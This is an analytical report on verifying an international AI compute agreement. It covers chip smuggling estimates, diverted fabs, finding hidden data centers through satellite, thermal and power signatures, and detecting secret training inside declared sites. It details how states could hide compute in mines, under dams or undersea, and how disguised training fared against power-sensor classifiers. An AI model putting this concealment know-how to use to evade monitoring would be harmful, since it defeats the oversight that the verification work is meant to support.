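The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's own. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which is generally legal.

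Epoch AI reached the number in two ways. It began by listing the cases in indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
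| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the total. Few of the allegations have been tried in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case arrived, and that possibly none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It treats about 80% of the overall reported volume as accurate. It also assumes that investigators and reporters have found only about 25% of all smuggling.

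The estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that investigators are assumed to have found. In a rough version of the calculation, three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's and all the others come to about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves 150,000, and dividing by an assumed detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, close to the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's simulation. A detection rate of 10% would give 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's interval for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of its width comes from the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI based its assumption partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where about 25% and 33% of cases come to light.

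The other method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising online that year, many with only a few dozen chips each. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and scales up accordingly. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

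Epoch AI then averaged the simulations from both methods, which narrowed the interval and raised the median. The narrower interval is probably too optimistic, because some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, and if the real detection rate is 10%, averaging doesn't make that less likely. Other estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI took its model of the dealers from the same CNAS work. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case came out, so one more big case could move all these numbers again.

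At the smallest scale, the accounts fail because a trader lies about the customer. US prosecutors arrested Greg Lui, owner of a California computer company, on 1 October 2026, and accuse him of sending $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order for 27 servers containing H100s, or 216 chips at eight per server. According to the indictment, the packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an accomplice soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone on to China. The United States didn't require a license for sales to Malaysia, so the sale would have looked normal in the manufacturer's records.

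According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, people connected with Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to OBON, a Bangkok company that was supposed to be building AI infrastructure in Thailand. The servers went to China. To fool compliance officers, the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from real servers to dummies. US officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON didn't have the 100 megawatts of data center space needed for so many machines. Nvidia replied that a startup's growth plans in a friendly country are no reason for suspicion. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

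Megaspeed is the best example of chip accounting at work. This Singapore cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, a shortfall of more than a third. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the US Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity in 2024, requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and inspected the company with Singapore's police the next month. The November 2026 statement announcing the criminal investigation mentioned no charges.

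Investigators are still finding new routes. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). US rules already require exporters to trace their end users, but *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a research group that investigates illicit trade, finds gaps in enforcement among intermediaries. The Commerce Department has responded by requiring licenses to export advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception for some US-headquartered buyers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged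 Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

A program with 10,000 H100e would need only 1.5% of the 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate. A government couldn't simply take those chips, though, because most have gone to companies that paid a high price for them and are using them. It would probably do better to run its own purchasing operation, as OBON's customers allegedly did. Smuggled chips are also harder to keep running, since Nvidia wouldn't repair them.

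Smuggled chips would also complicate the first declaration. Selling them inside China is legal, but declaring them would reveal the suppliers and how the chips came in. Beijing might therefore leave them out even if it had no secret program. The Americans would then see a gap of several hundred thousand H100e that looked just like preparation for one. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove the reason to hide them, though it would also reward years of smuggling.

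### A secret or diverted factory

A state that makes its own chips avoids scrutiny from foreign sellers. It would need lithography machines and the many other tools of a modern fab, chip design software, pure chemicals, HBM, a packaging line, and engineers who can keep the yield up. China is the only state under much suspicion that has most of these. In 2022, its largest chipmaker, SMIC, produced 7-nanometer-generation chips by multi-patterning on DUV machines, which CSIS says experts had thought impossible. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI data, estimates that Huawei has sold about 1.25 million Ascend AI chips since early 2024, equivalent on paper to about 700,000 H100s. Their performance in practice is less certain.

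EUV machines would help China make better chips with fewer exposures. CSIS relays reports that Huawei was testing a prototype that works much like ASML's, and that it allegedly aimed to make 5-nanometer chips by 2026 and mass-produce them by 2027. A working prototype is still far from mass production. IFP says Chinese AI chipmaking depends for now on imported DUV machines and HBM, and it wants the US to ban all exports of DUV machines that can make AI chips.

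Koopmanschap and Barten rule out secret fabs for frontier chips today because they would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines would probably prevent secret production for years. Both arguments are convincing for a new plant in a country without a chip industry, but China already has many chipmaking machines. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in post-sale checks let Chinese fabs keep restricted tools running. Inspectors would have to find and register the DUV machines already in the country before they could tell whether any had gone missing.

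A secret line would also be easier to disguise as ordinary production than to hide. Fabs make ordinary chips on the same DUV machines it would use, so satellite images could show the plant but not what it made. Engineers outside China can take apart a commercial chip to see how SMIC made it, but not if every chip goes straight to a secret program. CSIS expects the Chinese authorities to keep yields and production capacity opaque, and suggests that Washington might not learn of major advances until one or two years later.

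Diverting some output from a declared fab looks much easier than building a secret one. Huawei's Ascend 910B is worth about a third of an H100e, so 100,000 H100e would take about 300,000 of them. Assuming 30 working chips per wafer, the state would need 10,000 wafers, which is less than a large fab processes in a month. The fab's managers could also underreport the yield. If 55% of the chips worked and they declared 50%, a fab that officially made a million chips a year would have 100,000 undeclared chips to divert.

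Inspectors could catch this by counting the working processors as they came off the test machines. They could also check memory deliveries, because a state that imports HBM can't package more chips than those deliveries allow unless it stockpiles memory in advance, diverts memory too, or makes its own. This second check will weaken as China learns to make HBM. Halting production wherever tracking failed, as Koopmanschap and Barten propose, would give Beijing a strong reason either to cooperate or not to sign.

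### Counting chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors should track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centers. They think a state that had the chips could hide a cluster of 5,000 fairly easily, because it would need only about 6 megawatts, and developers are learning to train one model across many such sites. Inspecting data centers would also be wasteful and intrusive. By an estimate they cite, more than 80% of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor, and they compare the care this would require to the care states take with nuclear material.

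US export controls are a poor version of the system that Scher and Thiergart propose, so smuggling under those controls doesn't show that the system would fail. If Epoch AI is roughly right, hundreds of thousands of H100e disappeared from a supply chain that the US government was trying to control, and investigators found about a quarter of them. But nobody kept a register of where each chip was, nobody regularly visited the buyers, and sellers had a financial reason not to ask questions. Under an agreement with full tracking, moving a new chip anywhere except a monitored site would be a breach in every country. A buyer like OBON would have had to show inspectors a data center before receiving the servers.

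The cases also show that paper trails help investigators. Bank records, a purchase order and emails exposed Lui's alleged scheme, and Nvidia's inventory revealed the gap at Megaspeed. Epoch AI points out that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they can usually reconstruct the earlier shipments too. A state that smuggles chips for a secret program therefore risks exposure from every past transaction for as long as the program lasts.

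These investigations are slow. Prosecutors charged Lui about two years after the alleged shipments, and the Megaspeed investigation has lasted more than two years. A program with 10,000 H100e needs only 7 to 23 months after getting its chips to finish training a 10^25 FLOP model, so at the pace of these cases, a rival would find out after the training was over. Inspectors with standing access could work faster than prosecutors, who need evidence for a court, but no one has yet shown by how much. Larger programs are more likely to be discovered before they finish, because a 10^27 FLOP run on 100,000 H100e takes three to seven years, including preparations.

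Tracking would also need better identification than stickers. Some chips, including the H100, contain a secret digital key that can sign messages, so inspectors could check each chip for a signature that a dummy server couldn't produce. The same key could help locate a chip remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server. But if a state extracts the key, it can use another machine to answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined government and think that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof device for existing chips might take one to two years to develop and about another year to produce and install, but inspectors could only fit it to chips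 they had found.

The case for tracking is strong for chips made after the agreement starts but much weaker for older ones. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that no one has ever tracked existing chips centrally and that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find. They would also use intelligence services to look for undeclared sites, and they expect searching for buildings to be most useful if the parties only need to worry about data centers with more than about 50,000 chips.

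## What a hidden site shows through its power, heat and buildings

Unregistered chips still need electricity, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy, so the energy it uses to switch its transistors ends up in the air or water around it. The operator has to remove that heat as fast as the chips produce it, for as long as they run.

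An H100 draws 700 watts at full load, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Koopmanschap and Barten put a site of 10,000 H100e at about 10 MW. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows 150 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 15 MW for 10,000. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW for about a million H100e, or roughly 1 to 1.2 kW each with cooling. So 10 MW is a reasonable round number, though at the low end of the range. Scher and colleagues compare the draw of one H100 to that of an average American home, so the site uses about as much electricity as a small town, day and night.

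Outsiders can look for crews clearing land and pouring foundations. They can also look for a cooling plant, usually beside the hall or on its roof, and for a substation, which the site needs to lower the voltage of incoming lines unless it makes its own power. While the chips are running, a thermal camera can record infrared radiation from the warm equipment, and the grid operator's records show a load that barely changes between day and night. For the program that aims at 10^25 FLOP with 10,000 H100e, outsiders would have four to sixteen months to spot the construction and then about three to six months to detect the heat and load.

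### What satellite images show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst can identify in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters of ground. The data hall has a large, flat, pale roof. A warehouse looks similar but has trucks and loading bays along its sides. Backup diesel generators appear as rows of narrow boxes next to the hall. Cooling towers have large round fans. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, which show clearly only in images sharper than 30 centimeters. In the United States, a substation is an open gray lot full of transformers and steel frames, but operators in the United Arab Emirates may put substations indoors because of the heat, and many in China are indoors too.

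None of these features identifies a data center by itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relies on finding cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. A secret program could do without the generators, because a training run can resume from its last saved copy after a power cut. It can't do without cooling, which also happens to be the most informative of the three. Analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate:

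IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A data center's cooling system has to remove the heat from its computing equipment, power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these towers and fans, and the water flow in a permit document gives almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, its results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. However, it had tuned its model partly on the same data, and the method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

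Some large data centers have no cooling equipment visible from above. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, even though Amazon was not trying to hide anything. It can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors, so it probably draws more than 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less workable as chips pack more heat into less space, but a secret program could spread its chips out in a bigger building.

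### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what cooling equipment a site of each size would need and how many other buildings have it. Their data center counts come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Site | Continuous draw | Cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings | 335 to 1,325 |
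| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-meter container | Similar units on 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest site, with 10,000 H100e, stands out because it needs unusually heavy cooling for a building its size. Its hall fits into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. An array of towers beside a small hall is therefore unusual enough to justify closer inspection. Cooling would not make a site with 1,000 or 100 H100e stand out.

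This argument depends on the state building economically. Operators install cooling towers at 10 MW because smaller equipment would cost more to run, and they keep the hall small because floor space costs money. A government that cares more about secrecy than cost could put the same chips in one corner of a 20,000-square-meter factory, where a cooling tower would not look unusual. It could also use many small air-cooled chillers and pay the higher electricity bill.

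The only practical test behind the 10 MW limit is small. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program in 2025 that classifies buildings as data centers or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. The four misses are weak evidence about small sites, since a program that finds half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The perfect score on large sites is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the sample had included 30 of them, a program that misses 10% of large sites could still have found them all.

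A national search would also raise false alarms. If a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, analysts would have to rule out a thousand ordinary buildings to be sure of finding one hidden site. Most importantly, nobody had deliberately hidden the sites in Clymer's sample. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 H100e figure rests on Clymer's analysis alone. They add that smaller sites may be findable too, because intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research doesn't reflect.

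### What open-source trackers have found

Using images anyone can buy, the nonprofit Epoch AI has located data centers that hold a large share of the world's AI computing. By 3 December 2026 it estimated its coverage at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, up from about 15% in late 2025. A count from late November lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power. With cooling and other overhead, they could draw 19.6 GW, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 GW.

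Most of these finds, however, began with company announcements, news reports, social media or existing databases, and Epoch AI then used satellite images and permits to confirm and measure the sites. After The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss obscure data centers and that there are many below 100 MW, which is ten times the size of a hidden site with 10,000 H100e. Most of its sites are also in the United States, where local governments publish building and air quality permits.

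Coverage of China is thinner. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the private intelligence firm Strider working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, describes a national network of more than 250 AI data centers and a target of 105 quintillion operations per second by 2025. If the target counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 106,000 H100e, or an average of some 400 per site. China now has many times that much computing, so the sites have probably grown. But if many are still near that size, an agency would have to find a secret site among hundreds of similar legal ones that can hardly be identified by satellite.

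The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar view of the uses of images by following two known sites. One was a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards, five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that workers had not finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

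The other was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The analyst estimated the capacity of a new substation at 150 MW by comparing its footprint with that of a neighboring substation of known size, and the estimate agreed with the utility's plans. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered airplane showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. After local residents complained, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

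In both cases people already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are better for following construction than for finding unknown sites, and that even very large data centers may look too generic to find from scratch. Money is a smaller obstacle for a government than for a research group. At the lowest commercial price the Federation gives, about $15 per square kilometer, imaging all of China once would cost around $140 million, though images sharp enough to show fans cost more. Deciding which buildings in the images matter is harder than buying the images.

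Analysts can narrow the list of possible sites with sales records from equipment suppliers. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a data center contains many specialized components besides its chips, so these records could expose an undeclared site. They would combine the records with aerial and infrared images, then inspect the buildings that look suspicious. The records should help most with parts bought abroad, because a state that makes its own chillers and transformers, as China does, can keep the sales records from other countries.

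### Heat and electrical load

Ordinary images show whether a site has cooling equipment, and thermal images can show whether that equipment is running. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal images from space, released one of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, with pixels 3.5 meters wide. It shows warm and cold chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and the company says it can tell from the image which parts of the site are active. SatVu launched another satellite with the same resolution in March 2026. A hall of 2,000 square meters fills about 160 pixels at 3.5 meters, but only a fifth of one thermal pixel from Landsat-8, an older public American satellite whose thermal pixels are 100 meters wide.

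A 10 MW hall with 2,000 square meters of floor gives off 5,000 watts per square meter, about five times the strength of full midday sun. If that heat left through the roof, any thermal camera would detect it. Cooling towers instead remove much of it by evaporating water, which keeps the surfaces cooler than that number suggests, and an operator can spread the rest over a larger area. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the building may also stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run and need cooling around the clock. But the bitcoin-mining machines at the Rockdale site also run day and night, so heat can show that a supposed warehouse is full of running electronics but not what they compute.

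Electricity records have the same weakness. Cryptocurrency mines have steady demand, and the United States alone has 137 known ones with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten list chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and big hospitals among the other customers whose demand hardly varies. At 1 MW, the list also includes supermarkets and cold stores. The records are most useful when combined with images, since a plain building with unusual electricity use is more suspicious than either fact alone.

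Inspectors would first have to get the electricity records. Scher and colleagues think this is realistic because electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence and so easier to share, and an unexplained load could then justify a visit. This works when a company is hiding chips from its own government, but a government running the secret program itself can tell the utility to falsify its records.

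A rival can still look for power lines without anyone's help. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, but those facilities need far more than 10 MW. At Colossus, a small substation already there when xAI arrived supplied 8 MW, nearly enough for 10,000 H100e. A hidden site of that size might not need a new line visible by satellite. A site of 100,000 H100e almost certainly would, unless it was located next to an existing heavy power user.

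### Hiding the site

A state that expects this kind of search will design against it. Each of its options removes some of the signs but leaves others.

| Option | What it hides | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hall in a mine or tunnel | The building and the racks inside | Excavation, deliveries, power lines, an outlet for the heat |
| Part of a heavy industrial plant | Substation, power lines, round-the-clock load, some of the heat | New cooling equipment, a mismatch between electricity use and output |
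| Supposedly ordinary data center | Nearly everything visible from outside | Chip deliveries, staff who know |
| Military zone | Activity at ground level; guards and fences need no explanation | Construction and cooling in the open air |
| Private generation | Utility records, new power lines | Turbines and fuel supply, or a dam |
| River cooling | Cooling towers and chillers | Pumps, intake and outlet works, warm water if the flow is small |

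Digging is the most conspicuous stage of building an underground hall. For 10,000 H100e, a floor of 2,000 square meters with a five-meter ceiling means removing 10,000 cubic meters of rock, or at least a thousand truckloads of ten cubic meters each. A hall for 100,000 H100e would require removing roughly ten times as much. Using a disused mine would avoid most of the digging, and Teague and colleagues suggest that a state could pass off new digging as mining or civil works. The 1,250 eight-chip servers that make up 10,000 H100e would fit into a few dozen trucks, which could arrive over several weeks.

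Intelligence agencies already use geophysical measurements to detect underground construction, according to Scher and Thiergart. Once the site is running, seismic sensors might also pick up the vibration of its compressors and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the sensors have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a particular place but not to search a whole country. They also caution that damping the machinery's vibration could prevent the sensors from detecting it.

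The heat is harder to bury. To remove 10 MW with air that warms by 15 °C, fans would have to move about 550 cubic meters every second. Even with the air moving at a fast 10 meters per second, the shaft would have to be more than seven meters across, and a plume of warm air would rise from it. Water can carry the same heat in a far smaller volume. If it warms by 10 °C, a quarter of a cubic meter per second is enough, which fits through a pipe about 40 centimeters wide. An underground site near a large body of water is therefore much less conspicuous than one in a dry mountain.

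Hiding a cluster in an ordinary industrial building is probably easier than hiding it underground. Teague and colleagues consider such a building the easiest option of all, because equipment arrives in normal shipments and workers can come and go without raising suspicion. The biggest American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 MW, so a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e would account for 2% of such a site's load. In a smelter that uses as much power, inspectors could compare electricity use with the metal produced, but a 2% gap could easily come from an old furnace or a bad month. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would use 20% or more of the site's power, which is hard to explain in those ways.

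The most natural disguise for a secret AI site may be an ordinary data center. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can be used to tell AI data centers from others, since both have the same halls and cooling. Governments run ordinary data centers for tax records, telephone networks and intelligence work, and have legitimate reasons to keep visitors out. An inspector would have to look at the racks inside or trace chips to the site.

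Military zones offer the same excuse for secrecy on a larger scale. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that the new command complex in southwest Beijing could hide such a program, but no public evidence places AI computing there. Foreign satellites also watch such zones constantly, so an ordinary factory might be a safer place to hide one.

A state can keep the site off the grid by generating its own power. Gas turbines are a poor way to do this. At 40% efficiency, a plant that delivers 10 MW burns 25 MW of fuel, and all 25 MW leave the site as heat, including 15 MW from the turbines' exhaust and machinery. The turbines also need a pipeline or regular fuel deliveries, and their exhaust stacks are easy to recognize, as xAI's were. But private power plants beside data centers are becoming normal, and Koopmanschap and Barten think policies that encourage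 them may make another one unremarkable. Hydropower needs no fuel, produces no exhaust, and provides cooling water.

### Letting a river take the heat

How much a site warms a river depends on its power and on the flow:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (flow × 4.2 million joules per cubic meter per °C)

If a site releases 100 MW of heat into a river, roughly the output of 100,000 H100e, it warms a small river flowing at 10 cubic meters per second by about 2.4 °C and a large one flowing at 1,000 cubic meters per second by about 0.02 °C. A site with a tenth of the chips causes a tenth of the rise. A good thermal image would show a 2.4 °C rise against the water upstream, but no satellite could distinguish a 0.02 °C rise from the river's natural variation.

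These figures assume that the warm water mixes with the whole river. If the operator releases it at the bank, it stays near the surface as a warm streak for some distance. Teague and colleagues report that satellites with coarse thermal cameras tracked warm water up to 100 kilometers from the outlet of South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which has a capacity of about 5,900 MW. That plant releases many times more heat than any secret program would, and its operator makes no effort to spread it. A careful operator would release the water through many small openings along the riverbed, or upstream of something that stirs the river thoroughly.

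A hall of chips under a hydroelectric dam, one of the hardest cases for a rival to detect, could run without cooling towers, fuel deliveries or new power lines, and without warming the river more than the dam's spillway would. Water that drops 100 meters over a spillway warms by about 0.23 °C, because its energy of motion turns into heat at the bottom. If the water passes through turbines instead, that energy becomes electricity. If the operator then uses all of that electricity to run chips and returns their heat to the same water, the river ends up no warmer than if the water had gone over the spillway.

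A hall hidden at a hydroelectric dam would still leave some traces. Crews have to dig it, although construction or renovation at the dam would explain the digging. The dam also sends less power to the grid than its water should produce, and a rival that knows the height of the drop and the flow could calculate the difference. With a 100-meter drop and a flow of 1,000 cubic meters per second, turbines at 90% efficiency deliver about 880 MW, so a 100 MW program would take 11% of the output and a 10 MW program 1%. Only the 100 MW program would exceed the error in estimating a river's flow from outside.

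### Under the sea

The sea offers even more cooling than a river, and companies have already put servers in it. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed steel capsule off the Orkney islands from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1% of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan. Teague and colleagues concluded that a state could in principle hide a training cluster of 100,000 H100e underwater, but would probably choose something easier.

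Once the capsules are in place, outsiders would struggle to find them. The cluster would consist of 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. If it were 100 meters wide and released 200 MW of heat that mixed into only the top 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second would keep the warming below 0.3 °C, within the natural variation of the sea surface. Most open coasts have stronger currents. In calm water, such as a lake or sheltered inlet, the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, so those would be poor hiding places. SatVu's newer satellite wouldn't help much, because its camera works at wavelengths unsuited to measuring sea temperature precisely.

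Sound carries further. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a sensor could pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. At that distance, the sensor would usually be inside the target's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so someone would then have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to identify the source.

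The hard part for the state is building the cluster and keeping it running. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians fix many common faults by hand, such as by unplugging a cable and plugging it in again. On the seabed, they would have to raise a capsule first, unless the state had installed enough spare equipment to work around each fault. The site also needs a heavy power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 of the world's roughly 60 cable-laying ships can lay. Commercial ships carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can spot those that switch them off. A rival would therefore have its best chance of detecting the site during construction and repairs, but would have lost much of that chance if the state had laid the cable before the agreement began.

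### How far concealment can go

Cankaya (2024) argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that a state might mask any one sign, but that several signs together make large training sites detectable. The argument is theoretical, and its weak point is whether the signs fail independently. If images miss a site 40% of the time and power records miss it 50% of the time, both miss it 20% of the time, provided the failures are independent. But a state hiding a site chooses a place where both methods fail together. A smelter hides a cluster from both the images and the power records, and a hall under a dam hides it even better. Adding a third method that depends on power or heat would then improve the odds of detection much less than multiplying the miss rates suggests.

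Other kinds of evidence help more, such as a discrepancy in chip deliveries or an employee who talks, because a well-designed building does nothing to suppress them. Old images are useful for the same reason. Commercial archives hold years of them, so a rival that comes to suspect a building can look back at how the site was built, including work from before the agreement. The Ajman images, for example, show the foundations before they were covered. Analysts can sometimes use images from that stage to infer the layout of the racks, which later images would not show.

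A site of 1,000 H100e or fewer has almost no physical signs that a rival could search for, and a state could divide a larger program among many such sites if it accepted slower training. A site of 100,000 H100e needs a 100 to 150 MW power source and either a large excavation or a very big building, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult to conceal. They still conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, and they say there is large uncertainty about what concealment can achieve.

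## Secret training inside declared data centers

A state that cannot hide a data center can train in a declared one and misreport what the chips are doing. Every chip is where the register lists it, and the state does not have to explain the site's electricity use or cooling. If the state has declared a million H100e, it could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 33 days with 10,000 of them, or 1%.

Training secretly in a declared data center has a drawback for the state, because inspectors can install equipment there. Researchers have proposed five main kinds of check for such sites, most of which appear in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025).

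| Check | What it assumes | Maturity in late 2026 | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sensors outside the chip | The operator can't touch the sensor or corrupt its reference recordings | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites | Corrupted recordings; disguised training, at a cost in speed or learning |
| Compute accounting | Inspectors know how much energy honest work needs | Measurements on one older type of chip | Efficient hidden work that fits inside the margin of error |
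| Re-running declared work | Complete logs and machines that both sides trust | Startups developing it, research problems open | Records that replay correctly but misstate what the chips did |
| Network monitoring and limits | Inspectors cover every route in and out | Research designs | A route they missed |
| Security features on the chip | Honest chipmakers, and keys that a state can't extract | On sale, but not proven against states | Physical attack or a hidden flaw |

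### What training looks like from outside

Serving, or inference, is using a finished model to answer requests. Each request is separate, so only the chips holding one copy of the model need fast links to each other. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at one byte per weight, fits in the memory of 20 to 30 H100s. A training run on 10,000 chips needs fast links across the whole group. Training also takes more memory, because the chips have to store the correction for each weight as well as the weight itself.

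Training and serving also draw power differently. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as thousands of chips running near full power for days to months, with sudden drops to 20–25% of it. The power used for serving rises and falls with demand. Training chips also peak together, which leaves little spare power capacity. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers that found about 3% spare capacity in training and 21% in serving.

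About once a second during training, the chips switch from computing at high power to exchanging results, which takes roughly 30% less power. Because they do this in step, the power draw of the whole building rises and falls too.

### How well sensors can tell the difference

The best measurements so far come from single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or served 17 models or did other work. Their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The chip's own power readings would be easier to collect, but the operator's software reports them and could forge them.

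They then disguised the training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. Even when the classifier had not seen a disguise before, it caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed ordinary serving with a light form of training that adjusts only a small part of the model. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the dip in power at each update. Such light training is a poor substitute for pre-training, but a state could use it to improve a model it already has.

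Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, built a detector that learned only from recordings of permitted work, not of training, and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with serving, after a median of three seconds, but raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 110,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, which a large secret run would probably cause.

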